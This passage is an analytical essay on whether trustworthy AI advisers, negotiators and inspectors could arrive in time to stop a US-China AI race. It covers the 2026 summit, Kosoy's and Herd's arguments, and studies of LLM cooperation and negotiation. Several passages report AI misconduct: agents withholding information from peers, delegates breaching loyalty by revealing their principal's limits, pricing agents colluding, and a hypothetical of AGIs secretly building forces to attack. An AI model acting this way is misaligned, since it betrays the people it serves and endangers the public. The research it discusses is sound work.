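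Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip restrictions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules that might hold AI back at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city, and that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

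The most specific result concerned war. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This addresses the danger of an accidental war like Critch's Flash War. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

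Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there were clear limits. Critch has a similar worry.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

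AI assistance doesn't appear to have driven any of these decisions. In the public accounts, executives, officials and presidents made them, and AI appears as the danger or the prize. Officials may well have used AI to prepare briefings or drafts without mentioning it. The systems of 2026 were neither reliably aligned nor expert at diplomacy, so the modest results are weak evidence of what trustworthy advisers could achieve, and better evidence about the leaders who would receive the advice.

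Those leaders had already heard warnings from people who build AI. Amodei had said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. A more trusted adviser could change the minds of leaders who doubted such warnings, but not of those who believed them and wanted to win anyway.

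Trump's public remarks are more consistent with doubt, since he called the technology "almost completely good" while saying that it needed watching. Bessent's position is harder to change with a warning. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If someone thinks the danger comes from a rival's AI, believing the danger is greater gives them a reason to go faster. An honest adviser would have to convince Bessent that American systems were part of the danger too.

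## Would the help arrive in time?

The leaders of 2026 had no AI advisers, negotiators or inspectors they could fully trust. Later leaders may have them, but AI inspectors can't stop the race if they arrive after it ends. Optimists reply that aligned AI could quickly build whatever help is still missing.

### Leaving cooperation to the machines

Vanessa Kosoy, who had called the Production Web a case of ordinary misalignment, made this reply in the same 2021 discussion. She began by restating Critch's case for research on cooperation. Alignment makes systems somewhat less capable, so competing companies whose systems can't strike deals will give it up to keep pace. Systems that are good at striking deals could agree to keep it. They would also earn more, so competition would favour them once people knew how to build them.

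Kosoy saw merit in this, but thought people might not have to work out for themselves how to build such systems. Someone with an aligned but uncooperative system could ask it to design a cooperative one. She argued that uncooperative systems would also have a reason to change themselves "if they assign even a small probability to their peers doing the same". She wanted more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation.

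The race game at *q* = 10% shows when her argument about incentives works. Suppose a system can change itself to act like Tennenholtz's peaceful program, which is careful only with programs like itself. The system then gets 5 if its rival has also changed, and still gets 1 if not. If the rival has changed with probability *r*, the expected payoff is 1 + 4*r*, which is more than the 1 it would get without changing for any *r* above 0.

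But this assumes that the system can always recognize a rival that has really changed. Suppose there is also a probability *f* that the rival only pretends to have changed. If the rival is pretending, the system is careful while the rival goes fast, and the system gets 0. Its expected payoff falls to 1 + 4*r* − *f*, so changing is worthwhile only if *r* is more than a quarter of *f*. If *g* is 8, the system loses 6 instead of 1 to a pretender, and *r* has to be more than one and a half times *f*. The system therefore needs a good way to check its rival's software, which is one of the things Kosoy's delegated research would have to produce.

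A principal might also not think to ask for some of the help it needs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that intent-aligned systems could still get into conflicts their overseers would not endorse. It lists causes including weak cooperative skills and a failure to understand the overseers' preferences about cooperation. A government that doesn't notice such a weakness in its AI adviser won't ask for it to be fixed.

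Kosoy's own view depended on when aligned systems arrived. They might have to compete with unaligned systems already in use, and she doubted that alignment could ever come without any disadvantage. She therefore suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

### The period before the repair

Critch considered a similar idea in 2020. He accepted that a very well aligned system might immediately redesign itself to be more transparent and fair, since its user would benefit from a society in which such systems could coexist. But he did not want to rely on this, because he expected people to fight over opaque systems in the meantime, which would raise the risk of extinction. He thought that to bring the risk below about 3% or 1%, developers had to build systems that fit into society from the start.

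How much this matters depends on how long the unstable period lasts. If every system redesigned itself within a week, there would be little time for a disaster. Redesigning them would take much longer if each owner had to approve the change, test it and wait for rivals to do the same.

Critch also expected the spread of aligned AI to make society too fast and complicated for people to follow, so algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms. People could in principle slow the spread until their laws caught up, but he did not think existing legal norms were developed enough to manage this. Christiano replied that AI would also strengthen existing institutions, and that smarter people would hopefully improve their legal system as they demanded more of it.

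Shulman agreed with Kosoy that aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. The very capable advisers in his own argument would not exist yet.

Faster research doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because AI may speed up the race too. Suppose dangerous systems are five years of work away and a reliable inspection system is six. After three years, AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast. The remaining two years of work on dangerous systems then take eight months, while the remaining three years of work on inspection take twelve, so the inspection system still arrives four months too late.

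The inspectors would finish first if AI sped up their research more than 4.5 times while speeding up the other research only three times. They would also finish first if people had begun the inspection research 18 months sooner. Only 18 months of work would then be left when the speed-up came, and at three times the speed they would finish it in six months, two months before the dangerous systems arrived.

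### When obedient systems spread

In the post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers what happens if alignment succeeds and nobody stops the race. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge like power and because obedience looks easier to build than good values. If AI improves fairly gradually, the owners of the first AGIs will struggle to stop others from building their own. They would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war.

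More and more people would then control AGIs that can improve themselves. In Herd's scenario, every AGI obeys its principal, so any of these people could order one to hide, build up its strength in secret factories and attack. He compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, and he thinks the first attacker would probably win. Decent owners might wait in the hope of peace while a vicious one prepared to attack.

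One commenter saw a contradiction here, because if the first attack wins, the first owner of an AGI could attack to stop everybody else. Herd replied that a successful attack could still be difficult and bloody, so people might put it off until the danger was worse or a worse person acted. He later came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably try to prevent its spread even if this was risky.

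After the discussion, he concluded that the world could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of these systems, "but not indefinitely", unless the systems invented forms of coordination that no human had thought of.

Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that *n* owners get through *t* years without a disaster is then 0.99 to the power *nt*, so the risk rises with the number of owners. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster in ten years at annual rates of 1% and 0.1% per owner.

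| Yearly chance per owner | 5 owners | 50 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

Coordination could lower the risk by limiting the number of owners or by making each one safer. Keeping the number at five instead of fifty reduces the risk as much as making all fifty owners ten times safer.

The risk of disaster grows with the number of years, just as it does with the number of owners. If five owners each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 99% after a century. This fits Herd's "not indefinitely", but only if the yearly chance stays the same. If it started at 1% per owner and halved every decade, the total risk would level off at about 63%. If it started at 0.1%, the total would be about 10%. A small group of owners could therefore survive for a very long time if they kept getting better at avoiding disaster.

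Herd points to nuclear weapons, which nine states now hold and which have not yet caused such a disaster. States have held these weapons for roughly 500 country-years in total, the same exposure as fifty owners over ten years. If each state had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been below 1%. The true yearly chance per state was probably much lower than 1%, unless the world has been extraordinarily lucky.

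The yearly chance per owner might not be as low for AGI as for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are hard to build in secret, and a state that attacks with them has to expect retaliation. In Herd's scenario, an owner can prepare in hiding and win with one attack. One commenter accepted that attackers might have such an advantage in biotechnology but doubted it for most other technologies. Another suggested that every new owner would also be a potential ally against an aggressor. If so, the yearly chance per owner would fall as the number of owners grew, and the table would overstate the risk for fifty, but allies can help only if they survive the first attack.

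Herd hopes the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI will understand the danger, declare a global moratorium and share the benefits with other countries. They would use their obedient systems to enforce the moratorium and to work out how to build an AI that could be trusted to act on good values without orders. This plan is Kosoy's delegation on a larger scale, and it requires leaders to give up the most powerful tool anyone has had.

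*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* recommends the opposite order, with AI that serves society built first. Such an AI could make it less likely that anyone would build AI loyal only to its user, or limit the harm if someone did. This order avoids asking the powerful to give anything up later. But if Herd is right that obedience is easier to build, developers would have to finish an AI that serves society before any rival finished an obedient one.

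### Do the skills for racing come first?

Developers already use AI to build better AI. The older models in Anthropic's software conflict could also program well, but they seldom reached a truce.

One reason to expect such a lag is that code is easier to test than an agreement. A developer can run a program and see within seconds whether it works, then train a model on millions of such attempts. An arms treaty faces its real test when someone tries to cheat, perhaps years after it is signed.

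Game experiments suggest that competitive skill comes more easily than cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that leading models were similarly competent at competitive games, but their cooperation rates differed by a factor of up to 48. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. The company that trained a model explained more of the difference than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

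Cooperation seems to depend on how developers train their models, so they don't need to wait for smarter systems. But developers in a race may not train their models to cooperate, because a model that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma earns more for its principal than one that cooperates.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models without this temptation. Ten copies of a model each had different information, and to finish its tasks, each copy needed information that others held. No copy lost anything by sharing, and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of what perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, general ability didn't predict the result.

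To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%, because the copies of o3 withheld or delayed the information.

This counts against the idea that cooperation comes automatically with intelligence. It is weaker evidence against Kosoy, because the copies were failing to do what their instructions asked, which better alignment should fix. The researchers also found simple remedies. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the tasks. The models date from around 2025, and Mythos 5 later did much better in Anthropic's information-sharing test.

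Negotiation between parties with different interests has also improved, but agents are slow to reach deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information bargained over supply contracts. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95% of the available gains, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark of rational bargaining. After accounting for losses from delay, the agents kept only 66% of the gains, compared with 96% for the benchmark. More capable models captured more of the gains, so some of this skill may come with general progress in AI.

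An AI delegate can close a deal and still serve its principal badly. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on everyday negotiations such as refunds and deposits. The models succeeded without breaching loyalty, confidentiality or the limits of their authority in 6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Almost half of all agreements breached at least one duty to the principal. Some models often revealed the worst terms their principal would accept, and one such sentence could cost the principal the whole gain from the deal. Simple rule-based agents succeeded in 92% of cases, so the task was possible. These models are not yet reliable enough for a government to use in arms talks.

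Verification needs more work, since the RAND team's technical checks were not ready for use. Diplomacy may then add years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and signed a treaty in August 1963. They disagreed for years about inspections for underground tests, then left those tests out of the treaty and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks.

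An AI negotiator that drafted faster could have saved them little of that time. A trustworthy way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes might have saved years, though the 1962 Cuban missile crisis also made both sides more willing to sign.

AI may leave much less time. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, it would grow from one hour to about a thousand hours during a five-year negotiation. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving people only months to make decisions that used to take years.

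### Building the tools early

80,000 Hours recommends building coordination tools before the most dangerous systems arrive. Having good verification a few months earlier could let rivals agree on safety commitments in time. Companies may develop some of these tools for profit, but perhaps not until after AGI. Useful technology can also sit unused for years. The methods behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived in late 2020. Unlike slowing a race, starting to build these tools doesn't require rivals to agree.

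The organisation would like to see perhaps a few hundred people enter the field, but is unsure which projects would help most. Christiano had made a related recommendation in 2020, ranking work to improve AI at the tasks most useful for guiding society among the most important research other than alignment.

These tools could also make the race faster or more dangerous. Better forecasting may make AI systems better at planning, and successful projects could attract more money to AI generally. 80,000 Hours expects the effect on investment to be tiny compared with the billions already going into AI. Christiano noted that better cooperation, like greater intelligence, helps people deal with problems but also brings future problems sooner. He thought improving cooperation had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making their beliefs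 more accurate.

Rivals could also use the tools against each other or the public. A developer could use a forecasting system to find the best moment to pull ahead, and several companies could have their negotiating agents fix prices, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. 80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are uncommon and most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failing to find better options. It also wants many people to have access to the tools, so no single group gains a dangerous advantage.

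That reply does not cover the race game at *q* = 10%, where both developers go fast without being malicious or mistaken.

An inspection tool is harder to misuse in this way, because a developer can't use it on a rival that refuses access. That makes verification a safer early investment than forecasting or persuasion, which one side can use alone. A cartel could still use inspectors to check that its members were keeping prices high, so a regulator would need to know what the companies had agreed to check.

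Inspection tools also need an early start because rivals will want to see them work before relying on them. The United States and China could first try the tools on something minor, such as confirming a report made through the incident channel they agreed on in 2026. A false alarm there would cause some embarrassment, while the same mistake under a treaty with automatic penalties could restart the race.
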